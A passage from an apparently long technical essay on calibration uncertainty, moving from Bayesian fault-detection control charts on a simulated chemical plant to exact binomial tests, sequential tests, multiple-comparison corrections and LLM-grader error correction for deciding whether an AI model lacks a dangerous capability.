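| Shared lengthscale, fixed | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Shared lengthscale, posterior mean | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
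| One lengthscale per variable, fixed | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| One lengthscale per variable, posterior mean | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The detection figures here are averages of the rates for the individual faults, and some differ from the paper's printed averages. For SPE with a shared lengthscale, the printed averages rise from 0.56 to 0.68, but the averages of the 21 individual rates rise only from 0.61 to 0.63. For T² with separate lengthscales, the printed average is 0.58 for both charts, while the individual rates average 0.53 and 0.54.

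The team also gives each chart a composite score, the average of its detection rate and one minus its false-alarm rate. A chart that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at every reading. A few of the published scores don't match the rates reported beside them, so the individual rates are better evidence. For fault 21, Duma and colleagues report that the score rises from 0.50 to 0.81 and cite this as one of the notable improvements, but the rates for the posterior-mean charts give about 0.66. For fault 7, the reported score for the fixed charts is 0.83, but the rates give about 0.67.

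### Five faults produce most of the false alarms

With a shared lengthscale, faults 3, 9, 15, 16 and 21 account for 84% of the fixed charts' average false-alarm rate on T² and 92% on SPE. Each cell below gives the T² rate, then the SPE rate.

| Fault | Fixed, false alarms | Fixed, detection | Posterior mean, false alarms | Posterior mean, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
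| 9 | 0.49, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.31 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 15 | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.12 |
| 21 | 0.99, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.22, 0.40 |

For fault 3, the fixed charts signal almost continuously both before and after the fault begins, while the posterior-mean charts rarely signal in either period. An operator could not detect the fault from either set of charts. For fault 9, the fixed charts signal more often before the fault than after it begins.

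*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows a common practice of leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15, on the grounds that they produce no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. Leaving them out here would cut the fixed charts' false-alarm rates roughly in half, to 0.12 for T² and 0.10 for SPE.

Faults 3 and 9 may be detectable, though. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) notes that specialists regard them as undetectable, but reports that methods able to follow curved relationships detected even weakened versions of them. In their earlier paper, Duma and colleagues also detected fault 3, using a different kernel with a separate parameter for each variable. When they trained that kernel on faults 1 and 3, it still detected fault 9, though less well than the easier faults.

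A fault can't cause alarms before it starts, so the differences between rows must come mainly from the calibration. The team appears to have calibrated the kernel separately for each fault, using labelled examples of that fault. If the faulty readings look just like healthy ones, the classifier has almost nothing to learn from, and the optimiser may end up with a strange lengthscale. For faults 3 and 21, the classifier ranked a faulty reading above a healthy one only 49% and 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This can't fully explain the differences, because the classifier also did badly on faults 18 and 19, where the fixed charts had false-alarm rates of 0.11 or less.

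On the other 16 faults, the fixed charts' false-alarm rates are much lower, averaging 4.8% for T² and 2.0% for SPE. The posterior-mean charts reduce these to 0.8% and 0.3%. They also raise average detection from 0.50 to 0.58 for T² and from 0.56 to 0.79 for SPE. For fault 14, a sticking valve, SPE detection rises from 0.09 to 1.00. The posterior-mean charts are better overall, although T² detection of fault 11 drops from 0.36 to 0.09.

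### A better lengthscale could explain the gain

However, correcting an overconfident limit by moving it outwards, as on the bottling line, reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. Here, both errors fell, so the statistic itself has become better at separating healthy readings from faulty ones, and a better lengthscale would have that effect.

Tan and colleagues explain that when the lengthscale is extremely short, every reading resembles only itself, so the monitor flags any new reading that isn't an exact copy of one in the reference data. False-alarm rates of 95% to 100% on healthy data look very much like this extreme case. In Tan and colleagues' own simulated example, a kernel width smaller than the best one caught every fault but had a high false-alarm rate. The best width still caught every fault, and its false-alarm rate was close to the intended 1%.

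The posterior moved in the helpful direction, at least where Duma and colleagues describe it. For fault 1, all four of their sampling methods gave a longer lengthscale than the optimiser had. This is a little surprising. If the optimiser had found the values that best fit the labelled data, a prior centred on those values would normally keep the posterior's peak there. The shift suggests that the optimiser stopped at other values or used a somewhat different objective.

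Duma and colleagues acknowledge that kernel parameters that work well for a classifier may work poorly for a control chart. Their classifier separated fault 1 perfectly, yet the fixed charts with the same parameters detected only 66% of the faulty readings. The posterior-mean charts detected 99% of them on T² and 100% on SPE.

The bands support the same conclusion. Duma and colleagues found them very narrow during normal operation and much wider after a fault had started. Plausible kernels therefore appear to nearly agree during normal operation, which is the only time false alarms can occur. If that also holds for fault 3, uncertainty about the kernel is far too small to explain a drop in false alarms from 98% to 1%. The optimiser's lengthscale would have been wrong, well outside the plausible range under the posterior.

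With separate lengthscales, the fixed charts have false-alarm rates of 1% or less on all five of the troublesome faults, and propagating the uncertainty changes almost nothing. This kernel has many more parameters to estimate, which would ordinarily leave more room for calibration error, but Duma and colleagues suggest that the extra flexibility absorbs some of the uncertainty. Sarfraz (2025) also found narrower bands and more accurate detection with separate lengthscales in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control*, a master's thesis on the same approach.

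Choosing a single lengthscale by a simple rule also did little harm. The team tried ten rules that use only healthy data, such as taking the median distance between pairs of readings. Seven of them gave fixed charts with an average composite score of 0.83 or 0.84, compared with about 0.77 when the score is calculated from the rates for the posterior-mean charts in the main experiment. The comparison is rough, since the team published only composite scores for these rules and may have combined the two charts differently. Still, a simple rule with no propagation seems to have done at least as well as the full Bayesian procedure.

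One of the seven rules picks the lengthscale whose control limits vary least when the healthy data are resampled. It scored 0.83, the same as the median distance, which suggests that unstable limits were not the main problem.

None of this affects the arithmetic for the 20-bottle chart, where the excess false alarms follow from the estimation error alone. But it means the simulated chemical plant adds little experimental support for that arithmetic.

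### Nobody checked the false-alarm rate against a target

Duma and colleagues compare the fixed charts with the posterior-mean charts but not with a nominal rate, so their results can't show directly whether the fixed limits were overconfident. If the target is the 1% used in their earlier paper, the fixed charts exceed it even on the 16 easier faults. If it is the 5% used for the warning limit, they average slightly below it. The posterior-mean charts, at about 0.6% for T² and 0.2% for SPE over all 21 faults, would be underconfident against either target.

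Averaging T² over the posterior draws doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, just as the posterior probabilities that Ross monitored needed a separately calibrated threshold. The predictive limit for the bottling line also averages over the posterior, but it averages the chance that a healthy bottle crosses the limit, not the chart itself. If half the plausible kernels put a reading far above the limit and half put it slightly below, the averaged chart is above the limit, and only the band shows the disagreement.

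Because the plant is simulated, a direct test would be fairly easy. The researchers could generate many sets of healthy reference data, calibrate a monitor on each, and count the alarms over long healthy runs. They could also add a third chart that uses the centre of the posterior as a single fixed setting. If this third chart performed as well as the posterior-mean chart, the benefit would have come from the better setting, not from propagation. If it had more false alarms at the same detection rate, that would be good evidence for the original claim.

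### Uneven sampling and borrowed labels

The draws vary in quality. Successive draws in a Markov chain resemble one another, so statisticians report an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. For the lengthscale and the overall scale, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one of the team's four methods, had an effective sample size of about 18, and a related method had 41. With 18 independent draws, the error in an estimated posterior mean is about a quarter of the posterior's standard deviation, and the estimated edges of a 95% band are very unreliable.

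This weakness matters less because the main charts use a different, adaptive method. Its effective sample sizes are between 305 and 486, so the error in the mean is at most about 6% of the posterior's standard deviation. But with a second way of calibrating the kernel, one of the four samplers explored a different range of lengthscales from the others, so the choice of method can affect the answer.

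The difficulty is more serious when a factory has no examples of faults. The team then picks a lengthscale from healthy data, builds a provisional chart, and uses it to label new readings as healthy or faulty. They feed these labels into the Bayesian step as though they were observed. If the provisional chart misses a fault, the faulty readings enter the calibration as healthy ones, and the posterior shifts towards kernels under which the fault looks normal. More readings would narrow the posterior without correcting the mistake, since the calculation does not allow for wrong labels.

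The bands were wider under this approach than with true labels, and every draw still detected the fault in the example that Duma and colleagues show. That is reassuring for faults the provisional chart can already detect, but for fault 3, where that chart scored 0.51, the labels would be close to random. Ross avoids this kind of feedback by fixing the reference distribution before monitoring begins, so new readings cannot change what counts as healthy.

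## Clearing a model on a finite number of trials

A developer can clear a dangerous model by chance even when it has no calibration parameters to estimate. Suppose everyone agrees that a model is dangerous if it succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at a certain kind of task, so the capability threshold is a known success rate, p₀. Suppose also that the trials are independent, the grader never errs and the tasks represent the real danger. Actual evaluations meet none of these three conditions, but the simple case shows how much error comes from the number of trials alone.

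### Fifty trials and a threshold of 20%

The developer runs 50 trials and clears the model if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of them, which means nine times or fewer. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so a model with true success rate p succeeds exactly k times with probability

C(50, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, k) counts the ways to place k successes among 50 trials. For a model exactly at the threshold, the probabilities of zero to nine successes add up to 44%. The developer would clear this dangerous model almost every other time.

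The same sum gives the cut-off for an exact test. A model at the threshold has a 4.8% chance of five successes or fewer and a 10.3% chance of six or fewer. A developer who wants a false-clearance rate of at most 5% can therefore clear the model only if it succeeds five times or fewer, an observed rate of at most 10%. The guard band is the gap of 10 percentage points between this cut-off and the capability threshold.

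The guard band also holds back harmless models. With 50 trials, a model whose true rate is 10%, half the threshold, clears only 62% of the time. This percentage is the test's power at that rate.

| Trials | "Below 20%" rule clears a model at the threshold | Most successes a 5% exact test allows | Exact test clears a model with a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 1 (4%) | 27% |
| 50 | 44% | 5 (10%) | 62% |
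| 100 | 46% | 13 (13%) | 88% |
| 200 | 47% | 30 (15%) | 99% |

With more trials, the exact test needs a smaller guard band and has more power, but the simple rule gets slightly worse for a model exactly at the threshold.

The number of trials needed depends mostly on how close a harmless model's true rate may be to the threshold. Reaching 80% power takes a little over 80 trials if the true rate is 10%, about 370 if it is 15% and about 2,400 if it is 18%. In *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, Jiang and Yang (2026) recommend planning factory samples this way, by choosing the smallest sample that gives a good process a stated chance of approval.

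In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves for deciding from a finite number of trials whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. They applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

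An exact test limits how often dangerous models are cleared, even when it is underpowered. With 10 trials and a threshold of a 20% success rate, it can't clear any model, because a model at the threshold has an 11% chance of failing all 10, which is more than the test allows. The risk is that a developer sees 10 failures, skips the test and reports that the capability is absent.

Ordinary error bars can also mislead in small samples. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives inadequate uncertainty estimates for small, specialised ones. In the 50-trial example, the usual formula puts the upper 95% limit for six successes at 19.6%. A developer who relied on this limit would clear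 the model at six successes, and the false-clearance rate would be 10.3%, about twice the intended rate. After no successes, the same formula gives a standard error of zero, even with only five trials.

### Factories toss the same coin

Manufacturers often approve a supplier only if its process capability index is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the process average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations.

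Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, showed that if a process's true capability index equals the requirement, its chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. Their proof excludes processes centred exactly between the two limits. More measurements narrow the range of processes whose chance of approval is near 50%, but they don't help a process at the boundary. With 32 measurements, a process whose true index is within about 0.05 of the requirement gets the wrong decision more than 30% of the time.

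To see how often this matters, Jiang and Yang examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the decision changed. For most dimensions it never or almost never did, but for 7.8% it changed in more than 20% of the resamples, and for 4.8% in more than 30%. Close cases are probably more common in dangerous-capability testing, since developers have most reason to test carefully when a model may be near the threshold.

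A guard band solves the problem at the boundary. If the manufacturer demands an observed index of at least 1.62 instead of 1.33, a process exactly at the requirement passes about 5% of the time. The international standard ISO 14253-1 uses guard bands to allow for measurement uncertainty.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, likewise want AI developers to show a large margin of safety before they argue that a model is incapable of causing harm. They worry that someone may make the model more capable after release, for example by giving it better tools. The guard band in an exact test covers only chance variation in the trials, so a developer would need to widen it to allow for later improvements to the model.

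### When the model never succeeds

A model with true success rate p fails all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a threshold of 20%, this probability falls below 5% after 14 trials, so 14 straight failures clear a model at the 5% level if the developer chose the number of trials beforehand.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the true success rate. After n failures and no successes, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 50 failures, the exact bound is 5.8%, and the rule gives 6%.

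The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this to any number of successes. It is the true success rate at which a model would have a 5% chance of scoring as low as it did. For five successes in 50 trials the bound is 19.9%, and for six it is about 22%. Clearing a model when this bound is below 20% therefore gives the same decisions as the exact test, but readers can also see from the bound how high the true rate could plausibly be.

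*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that AI engineers are commonly advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied test cases. That may be enough to find faults to fix, but 10 cases are weak evidence that a capability is absent. A model that fails all 10 could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the zero-success formula to safety testing, where a trial is usually a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer and a success is getting one. Kaur compared eight public test suites, including XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and SafetyBench (2,100). The suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. Kaur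 included both because people cite all eight to support similar claims about releasing a model.

The table gives Kaur's figures for false certification, the paper's term for the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers produces none in the whole test.

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
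| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, it takes 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no successes below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have that many, but none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%. Whether a rate of 0.1% matters depends on the threat. At that rate, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts and recognise a good answer would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

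Outsiders can rarely calculate these bounds themselves. Across nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

A developer can allow one success if it runs more trials. Against a threshold of 1%, requiring no successes in 299 trials or at most one in 473 keeps the chance of a false clearance below 5%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% clears the first test 74% of the time and the second 92% of the time, so the extra 174 trials prevent most of the false alarms that a single success would cause.

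### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur also argues against dismissing safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. To measure the strength of a clean result, Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate, p, with one half as large. The likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

is the chance of seeing no harmful answers at the higher rate, divided by the chance at the lower one. The further Λ is below 1, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate.

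With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, because a test of this size will probably find no harm at either rate.

Kaur also reports that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful answer. This is correct by Kaur's measure but easy to misread. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result does so more strongly. For 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a harmful answer that is evidence in the opposite direction only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. One reproduced example refutes the claim that a model cannot produce a certain output at all, however many clean trials came before.

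A better procedure can provide more evidence than a larger test. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If they try and fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that, at a rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failed attempt would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

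This advantage depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who asks 100 questions, basing each on the last answer, has completed one trial. To estimate the team's success rate against dangerous models, the developer also has to test the team on a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result of this test.

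### Setting the error rate from the costs

A false-clearance rate of 5% is a convention, and a developer could instead start from the consequences of each error. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a harmless one, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the odds after testing are at most 1/L. Since the test multiplies the prior odds by Λ, Kaur concludes that the developer needs

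Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀).

If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the evidence must favour the lower harm rate by 100 to one. If no answers are harmful, reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for factories. A manufacturer should approve a process only if the probability that it falls short is at most 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. A cost ratio of 19 gives a limit of 5%, and a ratio of 100 gives about 1%.

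In the 50-trial example, suppose that before testing, the model is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% success rate, or harmless, with a 10% success rate. The exact test's limit of five successes is then the best choice if a false clearance is between about three and six times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the developer should clear the model only if it succeeds at most once. A harmless model would then pass only about 3% of the time, so 50 trials are too few for a developer who considers a false clearance that much worse.

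The prior odds can matter even more than the costs. With an unacceptable rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 100, the required number of prompts falls from 915 to 478 if the developer thinks the model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and to two if it thinks the chance is one in a hundred. The arithmetic is right, because at one in a hundred, releasing the model untested already comes close to having the lower expected cost. But a developer who sets its own prior can justify almost any amount of testing. A limit on the false-clearance rate avoids this, although someone still has to decide how strict to make it.

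### Stopping early without raising the error rate

A developer can't keep checking an ordinary test and stop when the result looks good without raising the false-clearance rate, even if it seems wasteful to run 200 trials on a model that has failed the first 60. Suppose the developer applies the exact test after 50 trials and, if the model doesn't clear, runs 50 more and applies the 100-trial version. Each test alone has a false-clearance rate below 5%, but a model at the threshold has two chances to pass and clears 7.7% of the time.

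A sequential probability ratio test lets a developer check the results after every trial. To compare a dangerous success rate of 20% with a harmless rate of 10%, the developer starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, after each success. The developer clears the model if the ratio reaches 20 and declines to clear it if the ratio falls to 1/5.

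A model that always fails clears the sequential test after 26 trials, compared with 14 when the developer fixes the number in advance. The sequential test needs more trials here because it lets the developer stop at any time. For a model with a true rate of 10%, though, it takes about 65 trials on average, while a fixed test with similar error rates needs slightly more than 100. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. Individual runs can still take much longer, so a developer with a release date can't plan around the average alone.

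*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, explains such tests as bets against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the model succeeds 20% of the time, which makes the average multiplier per trial 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The false-clearance rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the developer looks at the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* uses the same idea for audits in which the auditor may also choose each new test based on earlier ones.

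Other early-stopping methods have a different goal, a precise score. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a 97% Bayesian interval for the model's score is narrower than a chosen width, or when further trials barely narrow it. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each and a target width of 5 percentage points, the tool would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average.

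Whether to clear a model depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold as well as how precise it is. If the threshold is 20%, the tool may stop at an estimate of 19%, give or take 2.5 points, when the true rate could still be on either side of the threshold. If the estimate is 2%, a much wider interval would be enough to clear the model. Stopping early is also risky when successes are rare, so for estimated rates below 1% Pilditch requires an interval five times narrower. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, and Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

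### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability. Statisticians often make each test stricter when they run several, because every extra test adds another chance of error. Whether a developer needs this correction depends on what it intends to claim.

Suppose the developer clears a model only if it passes all five of its tests, each with a false-clearance rate of 5%. A model that has reached the threshold for cyberattacks, for example, must still pass the cyberattack test, and its chance of doing so is at most 5%. The other four tests can only lower the chance of clearance. The overall false-clearance rate is therefore at most 5% without any correction, even if the results of the five tests are related.

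This protection also makes harmless models more likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 10% on each of five independent 50-trial tests passes each one 62% of the time but passes all five only 9% of the time. It passes all five 52% of the time with 100 trials per test and about 95% of the time with 200.

Suppose the developer reports each result separately and drops the safeguards for every capability that appears absent. A model at all five thresholds then has a 23% chance of at least one false clearance if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers this to 5% or less by dividing the permitted error rate equally among the tests, so that each is allowed 1%. In a 50-trial test, the developer could then allow at most three successes, and a model with a true rate of 10% would pass only 25% of the time.

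Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also discuss the Simes correction, which is less strict when several tests give strong results. By itself, it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold, not which one. More refined methods can identify individual capabilities, but their advantage over Bonferroni depends on which tests the statistician groups together. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which studies decisions about shipping product changes, found that two such methods approved 4.5 to 4.6 percentage points more changes than Bonferroni when the correction covered only the measures that had to improve. Without that restriction, one of them, Holm's method, was nearly equivalent to Bonferroni.

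Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide a danger. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss experiments that measure how much a model helps people with harmful tasks. The usual statistical test assumes that the model gives no help, so a Bonferroni correction makes real help harder to detect. They recommend lenient corrections and enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If an experiment finds no significant effect, they recommend testing whether the effect is small enough to be acceptable before claiming that the model is safe.

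### What strict tests cost

False alarms from strict tests may delay useful products or add unnecessary safeguards. Strict tests also cost money. According to Pilditch, a single task in some evaluations of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars in computing. Sequential tests reduce the number of trials, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) finds that these savings often outweigh the extra computing needed for repeated checks.

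At $200 a trial, cost is a weak objection to a strict test against a 20% threshold. About 135 trials, costing $27,000, would keep false clearances to 5% and clear a model with a true rate of 10% about 95% of the time. But the 92,097 trials in Kaur's example for a harm rate of 0.01% would cost about $18 million.

Time can be a bigger problem than money, especially when the trials involve people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human studies can take months while new models appear from week to week, and warn that repeating a full study too often could stall evaluation. They suggest using cheaper benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help people, and saving human experiments for spot checks and cases where the prediction is worrying. Slow testing can also reduce safety because, as Pilditch points out, it leaves less time to fix the problems it finds.

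Much of this burden falls on models near the threshold. In Jiang and Yang's simulations and industrial data, allowing for uncertainty mainly changed decisions about processes close to the requirement. A model that almost never succeeds needs only a few trials to pass a strict test against a 20% threshold. But Clymer and colleagues expect arguments from inability to become less useful as AI improves, because systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

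For very rare harms, running more trials may not be realistic. Kaur calculates that if a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is dangerous when the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that developers in that position stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

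## Automated graders whose error rates are themselves estimates

An exact test assumes that every trial is graded correctly. Experts can grade 50 attempts correctly, but a developer with 10,000 outputs to check will usually have another language model grade them. This grader flags some harmless outputs and misses some dangerous ones. The developer estimates these two error rates by comparing the grader's labels with human labels on a small sample, so the rates are calibration parameters. As with the bottles, the developer can treat them as exact or allow for their uncertainty.

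### From a true rate to a graded rate

Call an output positive if a careful human would label it dangerous, and negative otherwise. Let t be the grader's true-positive rate, the share of positives it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of negatives it flags. If a share p of a model's outputs is positive, the grader flags a share

pt + (1 − p)f = f + (t − f)p.

This graded rate rises with the true rate as long as t is greater than f, so a tolerated true rate p₀ corresponds to a single graded rate, g₀ = f + (t − f)p₀.

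Suppose the developer tolerates a true rate of 5%. Experts labelled 200 outputs from earlier models, 20 as positive and 180 as negative. The grader flags 16 of the positives and 9 of the negatives, so the estimates are 80% for t and 5% for f, and g₀ is 8.75%. False positives account for 4.75 of those 8.75 percentage points, so more than half the flags on a model at the threshold would be mistakes. A model that never produced a dangerous output would still have a graded rate of about 5%.

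### Adding the calibration terms to the cut-off

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose clearing a model when its graded rate is below

g₀ + z_α √[ g₀(1 − g₀)/n + p₀² t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − p₀)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ],

with the estimates in place of t, f and g₀. Here n is the number of graded outputs, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled positives and negatives, and z_α is −1.645, as before.

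The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling variance of the graded rate. The second and third are the variances from estimating t and f. Their weights come from the formula for g₀, which multiplies t by p₀ and f by 1 − p₀. When the tolerated rate is low, uncertainty about false positives therefore matters far more than uncertainty about missed positives.

In the example, the three terms correspond to standard errors of 0.28, 0.45 and 1.54 percentage points, or 1.63 points combined. A plug-in rule uses only the first term and puts the cut-off at about 8.3%. Including all three lowers the cut-off to about 6.1%.

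Suppose the grader's true error rates equal the estimates, and the developer repeats the whole procedure with new human-labelled samples. The plug-in margin of 0.46 points is only 0.28 times the actual standard error across these repetitions, so the plug-in rule clears a model exactly at the threshold about 39% of the time instead of 5%. In the earlier inflation formula, this corresponds to an r of about 32.

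| Graded outputs | Human labels | Plug-in rule clears a model at the threshold | Corrected cut-off | Corrected rule clears a model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 21% | 5.7% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 39% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 46% | 6.1% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 29% | 7.3% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 21% | 7.8% | over 99% |

Grading more outputs makes the plug-in rule worse, as extra model trials do in the comparison with experts, and it barely helps the corrected rule. Collecting 800 human labels instead of 200 helps a harmless model much more than grading another 90,000 outputs does.

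### When the grader makes no mistakes on the sample

The corrected cut-off uses estimated variances, which are zero when the grader makes no errors, just as the ordinary error bar has zero width when there are no successes. If the grader flags none of the 180 negatives, the formula treats the false-positive rate as exactly zero. But a grader with a false-positive rate of 1.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

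This looks like the plug-in mistake again, but it doesn't cause false clearances here. The true false-positive rate can't be below zero, so an estimate of zero can only make g₀ too low. That makes the cut-off too strict, and the developer may hold back more harmless models. A rule that flagged models for high graded rates would raise too many false alarms.

A perfect record on the positives is more dangerous. Suppose the grader never flags a negative and really catches 90% of positives. There is a 12% chance that it flags all 20 positives in the human-labelled sample. If it does, the formula sets t to exactly 100% and the cut-off to 4.6%, but a model at the threshold has a graded rate of only 4.5%. Such a model is then wrongly cleared about 75% of the time. Averaged over all samples, the false-clearance rate is about 12%, more than twice the nominal rate, even with the corrected formula.

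Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid zero variances by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of human-labelled outputs. A record of 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22, which leaves some uncertainty. Their method estimates the true rate by reversing the formula for the graded rate,

p = (graded rate − f)/(t − f),

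and builds a confidence interval from the same three sources of variance. If the developer in the last example clears a model only when the one-sided 95% upper limit is below 5%, the average false-clearance rate falls from about 12% to about 2%.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 human labels. The 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the grader's errors almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide for many decisions about a threshold.

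### What the guarantee requires

Feng and colleagues describe their control of false clearances as a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem limits the rate to the nominal 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the inverse square root of each sample size. The remainder includes a constant whose value isn't given. With 20 positives, the inverse square root alone is 0.22, so the theorem doesn't establish that the rate is near 5%.

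In the worked example, using binomial probabilities for the false positives instead of a bell curve, the corrected rule has a false-clearance rate of about 3%, compared with 37% for the plug-in rule. The corrected rule's rate is below its nominal rate because an estimate of f that is too high by chance also raises the estimated variance, which widens the margin.

The guarantee is also only an average over the grader's verdicts on the human-labelled sample, according to the proof, although the theorem's wording suggests that it holds for the particular sample the developer has. With 10,000 graded outputs, almost all the chance variation comes from the calibration. About 92% of calibrations in the example have a false-clearance rate of 5% or less, but in nearly 5% of them a model at the threshold is more likely than not to clear. As with the shared expert score earlier, the same calibration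 error affects every model the developer tests with that calibration.

In one of the paper's cases, an unlucky calibration sample let a hate-speech classifier pass a test for error rates below 30%, although its true error rate was 41%. The sample had 25 human-labelled tweets, and the grader wrongly marked 9 of the classifier's 17 correct labels as mistakes, for an estimated false-positive rate of 53%. This raised the cut-off enough for the classifier to pass. Three other samples of 25 gave estimates of 0%, 8% and 16%.

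The grader's mistakes must also be independent of one another, and its error rates must be the same on the human-labelled outputs as on the new ones. The human labels must be correct. The developer must choose the grader using separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration sample makes its estimated error rates too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be poor when failures are rare. This is a serious limitation here because dangerous successes are often rare. They suggest the exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

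### The oracle gap

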